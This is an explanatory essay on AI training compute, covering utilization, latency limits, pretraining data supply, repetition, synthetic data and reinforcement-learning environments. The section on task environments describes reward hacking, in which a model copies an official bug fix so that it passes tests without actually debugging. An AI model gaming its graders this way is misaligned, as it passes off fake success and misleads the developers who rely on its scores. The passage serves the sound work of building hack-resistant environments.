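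In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the model makes a batch of attempts and trains on the results only after all of them have finished. Suppose most attempts take 10 minutes but the slowest takes 40. Most of the chips that generate attempts will then be idle for half an hour, and so will any chips reserved for training.

The remedy is to generate and train at the same time. As soon as one attempt ends, another begins, and the training chips use whichever attempts have finished. But some attempts then come from a slightly older version of the model. Training on attempts that are too old targets mistakes the current version no longer makes, so engineers limit the delay or give older attempts less weight. The benefit depends on how much the attempts vary in length and should grow as developers train models on longer tasks.

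### Training across several sites

Spreading a run across several data centres lets it use more chips than one site can power, but it doesn't make any single chip faster and usually lowers utilization. Data parallelism suits this best because the sites only need to exchange results once per step.

For a model with 10 trillion parameters, a full set of adjustments at 16 bits each comes to 160 trillion bits. A connection that carries 4 quadrillion bits per second could send it in 0.04 seconds. In 2024, Epoch AI considered such connections to be in line with existing trends, and thought 4 to 20 quadrillion bits per second would be enough for training runs of 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. It also thought that Google had probably already trained Gemini Ultra across multiple sites.

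For volunteers with ordinary connections of a billion bits per second, the same exchange would take 44 hours, so they must exchange results rarely or compress them heavily. They also need software that keeps running when computers drop out. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025) describes how recovering machines used to train INTELLECT-1, a community-trained model, could fetch their saved state directly from other machines. Such projects are useful for testing the methods but are far smaller than frontier runs.

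### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains in 16-bit arithmetic at 35% utilization, and its run makes progress 90% of the time. Better communication raises utilization to 45%, faster recovery raises useful running time to 97%, and lower precision makes training 1.5 times as fast:

(45 ÷ 35) × (97 ÷ 90) × 1.5 = 1.29 × 1.08 × 1.5 ≈ 2.1

The utilization figures must cover only the time when the run is working, or failures will count twice. They must also stay relative to the 16-bit peak. If the developer had moved to 8-bit and measured against the 8-bit peak, which is twice as high, utilization would have appeared to fall from 45% to 34%, even though training had become 1.5 times as fast.

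A 2.1-fold gain is useful, but it comes only once. In the table below, the number of H100-equivalents grows 2.4-fold a year, the rate estimated earlier for the world's stock in 2027, and the developer makes all its engineering improvements in the first year.

| Year | Compute from chips alone | Compute with better engineering | Growth with better engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 5.0× |
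| 2 | 5.8 | 12.0 | 2.4× |
| 3 | 13.8 | 28.7 | 2.4× |

The developer stays about ten months ahead of where chips alone would have put it, but after the first year its compute grows no faster than it would have with chips alone. Even perfect engineering, which no real system will come close to, would multiply compute by only 13 to 19, equal to about three years of chip growth. That assumes utilization rises from 35% to 100% and useful time from 90% to 100%, on chips whose 4-bit peak is four to six times their 16-bit peak.

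### The latency limit

More chips can't shorten a run indefinitely, because training proceeds in steps and each step starts from the result of the last. The number of steps is the number of training tokens divided by the batch size, the number of tokens processed per step. Llama 3 used batches of 16 million tokens for most of its training, so it needed about a million steps, each taking roughly six seconds.

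With the same batch size, a model trained on 200 trillion tokens would need 12.5 million steps. To finish in 100 days, each step could take at most 0.7 seconds. At 2 quadrillion tokens, the limit would be 0.07 seconds. In that time, data would have to pass through every layer in order and back again, with a delay whenever the chips exchange results. If a model had 200 layers and each needed at least 0.1 milliseconds on the way forward and 0.2 on the way back, a step would take at least 0.06 seconds, however many chips the developer bought.

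Larger batches reduce the number of steps, so batches of 160 million tokens would bring the limit back to 0.7 seconds. This works as long as the extra text improves the estimate of how to adjust the parameters. Beyond the "critical batch size", the estimate is already good, so most of the additional text is wasted. The critical size tends to rise during training, and Meta increased Llama 3's batches from 4 million to 16 million tokens as training progressed.

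Changing the model's shape also helps. The number of parameters grows with the number of layers and roughly with the square of their width, so a model with half as many layers, each about 41% wider, has about the same number of parameters but half as many steps that must run in sequence. Each layer involves more arithmetic, but chips can split that work between them. Very shallow models learn less well, which limits how many layers developers can remove.

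Even the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for the latency limit is about 600 times the central forecast for 2027, so latency shouldn't restrict pretraining soon.

It may affect reinforcement learning much earlier. Nesov points out that slow generation on older chips reduces the number of training steps that fit into a few months. If every step had to wait an hour for the model's attempts to finish, a 100-day run would have only 2,400 steps. Overlapping generation with training allows more steps, but the model then trains on attempts from an older version of itself.

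### Dettmers and Fu

In December 2025, two computer scientists drew opposite conclusions from these limits. Tim Dettmers of Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, known for his work on low-precision models, argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that GPUs "will no longer improve meaningfully". He thought performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and that chipmakers have since relied on features that can be added only once, such as high-bandwidth memory and 8-bit and then 4-bit arithmetic. Moving data takes more and more resources relative to arithmetic, so faster peak arithmetic is useless if memory can't keep up. He expected improvements at the level of whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027 and gave scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years".

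Dan Fu, of the University of California, San Diego and the cloud company Together AI, replied within days. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, used only about 20% of their chips' peak performance, and that inference often used less than 10%. He also argued that today's models are a lagging indicator, because developers trained them on older chips and smaller clusters than those now coming into use.

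Fu's 20% matches Behemoth's speed as a share of the 8-bit peak. As a share of the 16-bit peak, the same speed is 39%, about the same as Llama 3's. So the 20% is low partly because the 8-bit peak is higher and engineers hadn't learned to use it. Dettmers would say they can't use it, because memory and communication limit the speed. A low utilization figure can't resolve this disagreement over how much of the theoretical speed software can reach.

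Results since then support Fu on 4-bit training, which *Nemotron 3 Ultra* demonstrated at a much larger scale, but they don't yet support a general rise in utilization. The *Beam Model Technical Report* of 2026 reported only 21% utilization on new Blackwell chips, and engineers may need years to learn to use a new chip generation well. When the two men debated on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026), Fu added that AI agents could already help write kernels, the low-level programs that run on a chip. That could speed up the tuning, though it wouldn't raise the ceiling.

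Dettmers's predictions have a more mixed record. He suggested that Google's Gemini might signal a plateau in AI progress, but the best ECI score rose by about 11 points between December 2025 and September 2026. Epoch AI also found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The difference reflects memory and connections between chips, so hardware was still improving in the respects he considers decisive. This doesn't contradict his forecast for racks, since he gave them until 2027.

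He has a stronger case on the chips themselves. The Blackwell chips at Colossus 2 each count as about 2.5 H100s, but each contains two large dies where the H100 has one, so the gain per die is only about 25%. It is also hard to see what could follow 4-bit arithmetic, because a 2-bit number has just four possible values. And most of the growth in computing capacity now comes from spending, about two-thirds on a logarithmic scale at the growth rates used earlier for capital spending and computation per dollar.

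Dettmers is therefore probably right that the easy improvements to chips are running out, but wrong to infer that scaling must end soon. Scaling can continue for as long as companies are willing to pay for more chips. Fu is right that chips have unused speed, but using it would make them a few times faster at most. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel argues that designing models, kernels and chips together can turn several twofold gains into a hundredfold one. That is far above the 13- to 19-fold ceiling in the worked example, so most of the gain would have to come from better chips and from models that need less arithmetic, which a forecast should count separately from systems engineering.

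### An estimate for 2027

By the end of 2027, a leading training run might get 1.5 times as much useful arithmetic from each H100-equivalent as it would at 40% utilization in 16-bit, with an 80% range of 1.0 to 2.3. Most of the gain would come from lower precision, because the demands of larger clusters will probably offset much of the progress in communication and recovery. The low end would occur if other developers repeated Meta's experience with Behemoth. The high end would require 4-bit training to work at full scale, with most of the run on chips built for it.

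Applying the central figure of 1.5 would raise the 16-bit calculation for 2027 from 4 × 10²⁷ to 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The forecast of 5 × 10²⁷ already includes about half of that increase, so multiplying the forecast by 1.5 would count part of the gain twice.

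## Judging the supply and quality of pretraining data

Better engineering gets more arithmetic out of each chip, but a larger pretraining run also needs more text. With C ≈ 6ND and 20 tokens per parameter, the amount is

tokens needed = √(20C ÷ 6)

The 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in the first worked example needs about 34 trillion tokens, and a run with 100 times the compute needs ten times as many. If training compute grows fourfold a year, demand for text doubles every year. Web text grows by only about 3% a year, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025).

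### The stock of public text

The standard estimate of supply comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022; revised 2024). It uses Google's index to estimate that the searchable web has about 250 billion pages. At roughly 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, that comes to about 440 trillion tokens. The paper's simulation, which allows for uncertainty in each number, gives 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

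Most of this text isn't worth training on. Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could use 10 to 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without losing much performance. A share of 25% would leave about 128 trillion tokens. Models can also learn from the same text more than once, so they multiplied the usable stock by up to five, for an "effective" stock of about 400 trillion tokens. The summary in Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* gives 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

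Epoch has already revised its forecast of when developers will run out of text. In 2022, its *Will we run out of ML data?* predicted that they would exhaust high-quality text before 2026. Epoch later raised its estimate of the usable stock about fivefold, because carefully filtered web pages turned out to train better models than collections of books and papers, and another two- to fivefold, because models can be trained on the same text more than once. The revised forecast was that developers would use the full stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028, with a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

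That date now looks early, because training runs have grown more slowly than the forecast assumed. If the largest run reaches 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the end of 2027 and then grows between 2.6-fold and fourfold a year, it will reach 5 × 10²⁸ in late 2029 or the first half of 2030.

### Why sparse models need more text

Mixture-of-experts models do less arithmetic per parameter than ordinary ("dense") models, and for a given amount of compute they do best with fewer active parameters and more tokens. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) fits a scaling law to more than 280 models with up to 2.7 billion active parameters. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the best model with 32 experts needs 24.9 billion tokens, 2.6 times the 9.7 billion that the best dense model needs. At 10²² FLOP, the ratio is only 1.5.

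Extending that trend would close the gap well before frontier scale, but the extrapolation is far too long to trust. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) also finds that sparser models do best with fewer active parameters at all five compute budgets it tests, which implies more tokens at each budget. An allowance of a factor of 1.5 seems reasonable. Only the ratio carries over from the 2025 study, because its dense models do best with about five tokens per parameter instead of 20.

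The last two columns show how many times each run would have to go through 128 trillion tokens of usable text:

| Training run | FLOP | Tokens, dense | Tokens, sparse | Passes, dense | Passes, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First worked example | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | 34 trillion | 51 trillion | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Forecast for 2027 | 5 × 10²⁷ | 129 trillion | 194 trillion | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 100 times the first example | 3.4 × 10²⁸ | 340 trillion | 505 trillion | 2.6 | 4.0 |
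| Epoch AI's projection for 2030 | 2 × 10²⁹ | 816 trillion | 1,225 trillion | 6.4 | 9.6 |

Developers could change these numbers a lot in two ways. They could train a smaller model on more text so that it costs less to run. With five times as many tokens per parameter, a run with the same compute uses √5, or about 2.2, times as much text. The 2027 run would then need around 290 trillion tokens, almost the whole effective stock in Epoch AI's summary. Developers could also spend more of the compute on reinforcement learning, which doesn't use web text the way pretraining does. If half of the 2027 run's compute went to reinforcement learning, the dense model would need 91 trillion tokens instead of 129 trillion.

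### What data quality means in practice

Data quality has no standard measure. Villalobos and colleagues' working definition is that one dataset is better than another if training on it gives a better model at a similar size. Developers try to improve quality in four ways.

Developers remove duplicates from pretraining data because the web holds many copies of the same news stories, licences and product descriptions. Accidental duplicates do more harm than a planned second pass through the data, because they concentrate repetition on fewer documents. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) found that this concentration raises the loss when the total amount of repetition stays the same.

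Developers filter out spam, broken pages and text that teaches little. Villalobos and colleagues describe a 5-trillion-token web dataset from 2023 that outperformed hand-picked collections after its makers removed duplicates and filtered out about 30% of the text. In another experiment from that year, researchers cut a web dataset to 20% of its size by ordinary filtering. They then scored the remaining documents by how well a language model could predict them, and got the best results when they discarded half of them.

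A filter that keeps 10% of the searchable web leaves 51 trillion tokens, so the dense 2027 run would need 2.5 passes over them. Keeping 40% leaves 204 trillion, enough for a single pass. A developer with more compute should therefore often accept slightly worse pages rather than repeat the best ones until more repetition stops improving the model.

Developers also choose the mix of sources, such as code, mathematics, books and different languages, and one source can run out long before the total does. If a developer wants 2% of the 129 trillion tokens to be mathematics but has only 100 billion tokens of good mathematical text, it would have to use that text about 26 times. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) addresses this case, in which one source is scarce and the others are plentiful, and cites evidence that good text in one language can partly replace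 missing text in another.

Finally, developers use a model to rewrite pages. The model might turn a rambling forum thread into a clear explanation, or a textbook passage into questions and answers. The facts come from the original page, so rewriting can make them easier to learn without adding new ones.

Villalobos and colleagues considered data selection alone unpromising. In one study they cite, it helped about as much as a 20% larger dataset, and in another it helped less than tripling the data. These gains are useful but wouldn't replace the growth in text that larger training runs need.

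### Repeating the same text

Muennighoff and colleagues gave the usual account of repetition in 2023. They found that up to about four passes over the same text were nearly as good as fresh text, and summarised the returns in a formula:

effective tokens = U × (1 + K × (1 − e^(−R/K)))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and K sets how quickly repeated text loses value. *When Data Is Scarce* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) estimates K at 4.4 for dense models. At that value, four passes over a dataset are worth as much as one pass over 3.2 times as much unique text, and sixteen passes are worth 5.3 times as much. More passes can't raise this above 5.4 times.

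In this formula, another pass over the same data always helps a little. In practice, the model eventually starts memorising its training text and gets worse at predicting other text, which researchers call overfitting. Kim and colleagues point out that, before fitting the formula, the 2023 team removed most of the runs that overfitted.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, treat overfitting as a separate cost. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 passes. In the simplest version of their law, repetition adds a penalty to the loss:

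penalty = P × R × N/U

P is a fitted constant and N is the number of parameters. A larger model or a smaller text collection makes each repeat more costly. To test their full law, they gave it and the 2023 formula the same budget of 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The 2023 formula recommended a model with 950 million parameters and seven passes. Theirs recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and it won, with a perplexity of 17.7 against 19.3. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.)

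Chai and Xiong measured the value of repeats directly by comparing each repeated run with runs on fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after about

2.7 × (training tokens ÷ parameters)^0.24

passes. That comes to 5.5 passes at 20 tokens per parameter and 10.6 at 300. Model size hardly affected this number as long as the text grew with the model. When the text stayed fixed, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

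At 5.5 passes, 128 trillion usable tokens would supply about 700 trillion training tokens, enough to train a dense model with 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. This is slightly less than Epoch AI's projection for 2030 and 30 times the forecast for 2027. This estimate is rough because the formula comes from models with at most 361 million parameters.

### Using spare compute to save data

Some of the harm from repetition comes from poor settings. Weight decay pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training, which makes it harder to memorise individual documents. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay to ten times its usual value cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%. Kim and colleagues, who set no limit on compute but used only 200 million tokens of text, found that their largest models did best with weight decay at more than 30 times the usual value.

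They then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. Each model picks up slightly different patterns, so the average overfits less than one large model would. From experiments with models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they estimate that the best combination of better settings, larger models and ensembling could match the standard recipe with 5.17 times less text. An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, but they could train a single 300-million-parameter model to copy an ensemble of eight and keep 83% of the improvement.

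*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with 100 million tokens and models of up to 398 million parameters. An earlier recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10¹⁹ FLOP and then got worse with more compute. Tuned settings and ensembling lowered the loss to 3.27 with the same compute and to below 3.20 with ten times as much.

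If the fivefold saving held at frontier scale, the same text would support a training run 25 times larger, because compute grows with the square of the number of tokens. But these experiments used about a millionth of the text available on the web, and the fivefold figure is an estimate for a developer with unlimited compute. Frontier developers don't have enough chips to train eight copies of their largest model. The method is more practical for scarce subjects such as mathematics, where Kim and colleagues got better results from an ensemble trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens than from ordinary training on all 73 billion.

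Sparsity may also make repetition more useful. Wu and colleagues set half of a model's parameters to zero at any one time and changed which ones during training. This raised K from 4.4 to about 6.9, so repetition could be worth up to 7.9 passes of fresh text instead of 5.4. Frontier developers use a different form of sparsity, mixture-of-experts, so the result may not carry over to their models.

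The advice for pretraining doesn't apply to every later stage of training. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares training the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo3-7B on many passes over 200 worked solutions with training it for the same number of steps on single passes over much larger sets. With repetition, the model scored higher on reasoning tests and lost less of its general knowledge.

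### Synthetic text and distillation

Developers can also have models write new text. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were already producing 100 billion words a day, or about 46 trillion tokens a year. They calculate that 10 million people typing full time could write about 70 trillion words a year, but that this would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Developers can therefore easily produce enough synthetic text, but making sure that a model learns anything from it is much harder.

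Synthetic data works best where a program can check the output. A model can write thousands of solutions to a programming problem, and the developer can keep only those that pass the tests. The solutions that pass contain information the model didn't reliably have, since it couldn't predict which attempts would work. AlphaGeometry, which solves geometry problems, learned entirely from synthetic data. No program can check an essay on the causes of a war in a comparable way. In 2024, Epoch AI considered synthetic data reliable only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and coding.

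Distillation trains a "student" model on text written by a stronger "teacher" model, or on the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token. The probabilities contain more information than the text alone because they also show which other tokens would have been reasonable. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI's essay on software progress.

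The 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Training both models took about 103% of the compute needed for the teacher alone, so distillation saves training compute only for a developer who can use an existing teacher. It therefore helps followers most, since the leader has no stronger model to copy. Once one company has used 10²⁶ FLOP to develop a new capability, a rival with access to the model's answers may be able to reproduce much of it with far less compute.

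Leading developers still benefit from distillation. They can train a model too expensive to sell and distil it into a cheaper one, and Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's o3 came partly from GPT-4.5 this way. They can also distil an ensemble of models into one. Kim and colleagues even found that a 300-million-parameter model improved when it learned from another model of the same size and design. The gains at the frontier are real but much smaller than the thirtyfold saving in the DistilBERT example.

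### Model collapse

Some researchers worry about model collapse, in which models trained on the output of other models get steadily worse. Villalobos and colleagues cite Shumailov and colleagues (2023), who found that repeated training on model output makes a model's text increasingly uniform and unrealistic.

For example, suppose one document in 10,000 mentions a rare disease, and each new model trains only on 10,000 documents written by the previous one. Even if every model copies the frequencies perfectly, there is a 37% chance that none of the 10,000 documents mentions the disease. If none does, the next model never learns about it and can't pass it on. Rare facts and unusual styles disappear first, and errors can spread in the same way.

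The example assumes that each generation's output replaces the human text and that nobody selects the output. Developers can avoid both conditions. If they keep the original documents in every training set, the disease can't disappear from it. Villalobos and colleagues cite several studies, including the one by Shumailov and colleagues, in which mixing human and synthetic text reduced the problem. Filtering helps with errors because developers can keep programs that fail their tests out of the next model's training data. But it doesn't bring back missing subjects, and a narrow filter may remove more subjects, so developers need human text as well.

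Model collapse is therefore unlikely to stop a careful developer. Diminishing returns from synthetic text are a more realistic concern. Villalobos and colleagues also cite studies that found such returns, or worse scaling, from training on generated text. Keeping the human originals doesn't guarantee that more generated text will be useful.

### Is most algorithmic progress really better data?

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that forecasters underrate data. They usually attribute part of AI progress to growth in compute and call the rest "algorithmic progress". He thinks most of the rest comes from better training data.

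His main example compares two open models, Qwen3 and Llama 2. Their designs and training methods are almost the same, yet Qwen3 performs vastly better, and he thinks Llama 2 would have needed many orders of magnitude more compute to match it. Qwen3 trained on more text, but he attributes the difference mainly to large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions aimed at the skills that benchmarks measure. As evidence of spending on data, he cites Scale AI and Surge AI, two suppliers of training data that each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it apparently from AI developers. He sees few changes to algorithms that had a comparable effect, apart from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which also depends on good data.

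He compares the trend to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over the twentieth century. On this view, models have improved partly because their training data now resembles the tests. Llama 2 would probably still do better than newer models on obscure forum posts from 2008.

The argument would account for the gains in capability since Grok 4, even though no larger training run is known. It also explains why filtering experiments have produced such modest gains. Those experiments mostly select from existing web pages, whereas Millidge is talking about new data written for particular tasks.

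The evidence is thin, however. Millidge himself calls the case "theoretically just vibes". Epoch AI is sympathetic but isn't convinced that the explanation fits the numbers, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* offers a rival explanation based on scale-dependent improvements, but it measured loss and didn't test better data experimentally, so it can't rule out Millidge's account of the rise in benchmark scores.

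He proposes a direct test: train a 2022 design and a 2025 design on both 2022 data and 2025 data, with the same compute each time. The scores here are invented to show how to read the result:

| | 2022 data | 2025 data |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 design and training method | 40 | 60 |
| 2025 design and training method | 45 | 70 |

Better data adds 20 points with the old design and 25 with the new one, while the better design adds 5 or 10. Most of the gain would come from data, and some would appear only when a developer used both. A convincing version of the test would cover several scales, since some methods help more in larger runs, and would include tasks that nobody had prepared the data for. If the advantage of the 2025 data vanished on those tasks, the models would have become better at tests without becoming much more capable in general. The test should also count the compute spent on generating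 synthetic data, or gains from distillation will seem to require no extra compute.

If Millidge is right, developers can keep improving models for some time without larger training runs, as long as they can pay for the data. He is less optimistic about the longer term, because paying experts to cover every human skill would be slow and extremely expensive. The cost may fall as models learn to produce and check more of the data themselves, but how much they can take over depends largely on how many tasks a program can score.

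### An estimate for 2027

Text probably won't limit the largest training run of 2027. That run would need 129 to 194 trillion tokens, or 1 to 1.5 passes over the usable public text, and a second pass is worth nearly as much as the first. In 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated a 10% chance that a lack of data would halt scaling. The chance that a shortage of text noticeably slows progress by the end of 2027 seems similar.

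It can't be much lower, because the stock of data is so uncertain. If the size of the web and the usable share were both at the bottom of their ranges, only 13 trillion tokens would be left, and the dense 2027 run would have to repeat them ten times. That is unlikely, since Qwen3-8B was already trained on 36 trillion tokens, although that total may include repeated or synthetic text.

By 2030 the chance is more like one in three. A run on the scale of Epoch AI's projection would need six to ten passes over the data, and after that many passes the average repeated token would probably be worth less than half as much as a fresh one. Larger models could make up for some of the shortage, but Epoch AI calculates that with 300 trillion tokens, the gain would be equivalent to at most about 100 times more compute in a balanced run. Private messages and social media posts might add another two quadrillion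 tokens, but using them would violate people's privacy, and no single company has access to all of them.

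## Judging how far reinforcement learning can extend the data

In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own training data, and developers provide the tasks and a way to score the results. The data supply therefore depends on how many good tasks developers can make.

### How attempts become training data

The developer gives the model a task, such as a maths problem with a known answer. The model makes several attempts, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. A program scores each attempt, often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely.

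GRPO, a common version of this procedure, compares each attempt's score with the average for the same task. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, so the average score is 0.25. Each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure is 0.25 below it, so each success gets three times as strong a push as each failure, in the opposite direction. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the attempts even though the developer has paid for them.

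Hard tasks therefore need more attempts. If a model succeeds 2% of the time, eight attempts have a 15% chance of including at least one success, while 64 attempts have a 73% chance. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for an Epoch AI newsletter, and several wanted a success rate of at least 2 to 3%. Tasks also become less useful as the model improves. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports better results from permanently dropping any problem that the model solved at least 90% of the time.

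### Task environments

An environment consists of the actions a model can take, such as running code or clicking a button, and the files or software those actions affect. A task adds an instruction and a grader. For a coding task, the environment might be a copy of a software project with a known bug, and the grader would run the project's tests. For office work, the environment might be an imitation of Excel, and the grader would compare the model's pivot table with a reference solution.

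In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) count more than 35 new companies that sell environments. Older data suppliers such as Surge and Mercor recruit doctors, lawyers and accountants to write tasks and scoring rules. AI developers also build environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities secret.

A simple replica of a website costs about $20,000, according to Barber and Denain, while one interviewee put a faithful copy of a product like Slack at around $300,000. One replica can support hundreds of tasks. A task usually costs $200 to $2,000.

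These prices look less extravagant next to the cost of compute. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assume 64 attempts per task at 500,000 tokens each. At $15 per million tokens, that comes to $480, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task five times. A developer that spent only $100 on the task would then risk wasting far more than that on compute. Their company sells environments, so they have an interest in this conclusion. They also value compute at the price xAI charged customers for Grok 4, which makes sense only if customers would otherwise have bought the capacity.

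Developers can produce some coding tasks automatically. Kourabi and Patel describe a public pipeline that starts with 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub. It keeps only changes that make failing tests pass without breaking others, and further filters leave 21,336 tasks, less than 5% of the original changes. DeepSeek used a similar number, 24,667, to train V3.2. Another pipeline gets more tasks from each project by adding new bugs to working code.

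A frontier run could use far more tasks than this. Suppose half of the 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP forecast for 2027 goes to reinforcement learning, on a model with 200 billion active parameters. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6. With 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens, or 32 million tokens in total, using a task once takes

8 × 200 billion × 32 million ≈ 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

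The budget would cover about 49 million uses, or 10 million different tasks used five times each. At $200 to $2,000 each, those tasks would cost $2 billion to $20 billion. By comparison, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. With longer attempts of 2.5 million tokens each, 2 million tasks would be enough, though each would probably be harder to make. A developer could also repeat tasks more often or have AI systems build them.

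Building tasks quickly is difficult because a faulty grader trains the model to do the wrong thing. Suppose that, out of eight attempts at a coding task, one fixes the bug and three copy the official fix from the project's later history. All four pass the tests and are reinforced equally, so three-quarters of the reinforcement goes to copying. If copying works every time, it will gradually replace actual debugging while the score keeps rising.

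This is called reward hacking, and Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to it as the most important sign of a good environment. One founder said that checking for it takes "many many iterations". Quality control, more than a shortage of experts, is therefore the main limit on how fast suppliers can grow.

### How gains grow with compute

Khatri and colleagues found that performance follows an S-shaped curve as training compute increases:

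score = R + (A − R) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R is the starting score and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Progress starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off.

"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" reports experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly training a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems. The test was how often the model solved 1,000 problems kept out of training. In the longest run, of 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the rest. Three repeats of a shorter run suggested an error of about two percentage points in the estimated ceiling on the model's success rate.

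Short tests can be misleading because a method can learn quickly and still have a low ceiling. The two methods below are invented. Both start at 20% with B = 1. The fast one has a ceiling of 50% and reaches half its gain at 2,000 GPU-hours, while the slow one has a ceiling of 60% and reaches half its gain at 8,000.

| GPU-hours | Fast method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 35% | 28% |
| 8,000 | 44% | 40% |
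| 32,000 | 48% | 52% |
| 128,000 | 50% | 58% |

The lines cross at 16,000 hours. A developer who stopped the comparison at 8,000 would choose the worse method for a large run.

In the real experiments, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Longer attempts and larger batches slowed early progress but also raised the ceiling. The way the training procedure scaled the scores mostly affected the speed of progress. But when Khatri and colleagues removed one component at a time from their best method, most versions reached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed.

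The ceiling also applies only to a particular model and set of tasks. A larger mixture-of-experts model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute. So a flattening curve can mean that a developer needs a better starting model or new tasks, and isn't good evidence that reinforcement learning as a whole is nearing its limit.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) tested the S-curve on other models and subjects. The study fitted both the S-curve and a straight line, with compute on a logarithmic axis, to the first 200 steps of training, and the two fitted almost equally well. Training then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. A Qwen model trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on maths and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Predictions were reliable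 for maths but much less so for coding and planning.

Meta has also reported straight-line gains for its Muse Spark model, as Cheng and colleagues note, but those are gains in training scores. Khatri's and Cheng's teams tested their curves at no more than about three times the compute used to fit them. Predictions over that range are useful to a developer halfway through a run, but a forecast for 2027 may need to extrapolate much further.

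### New abilities or existing ones

If reinforcement learning only makes a model better at finding answers it could already produce, its gains might end once the model finds them reliably. Researchers test this with success in k attempts, written pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem that a model solves with probability p each time, the chance is

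1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With a large k, this reveals abilities that a single attempt would usually miss. Training can raise the single-attempt score and lower the many-attempt score at the same time, as in this invented test with two problems:

| | Problem 1, one attempt | Problem 2, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
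| After training | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each problem.

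Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the original model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest questions from one maths benchmark that it answered correctly, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. Coding tests, which are very hard to pass by guessing, showed the same pattern. The researchers concluded that current reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones, whereas distillation from a stronger model can add them.

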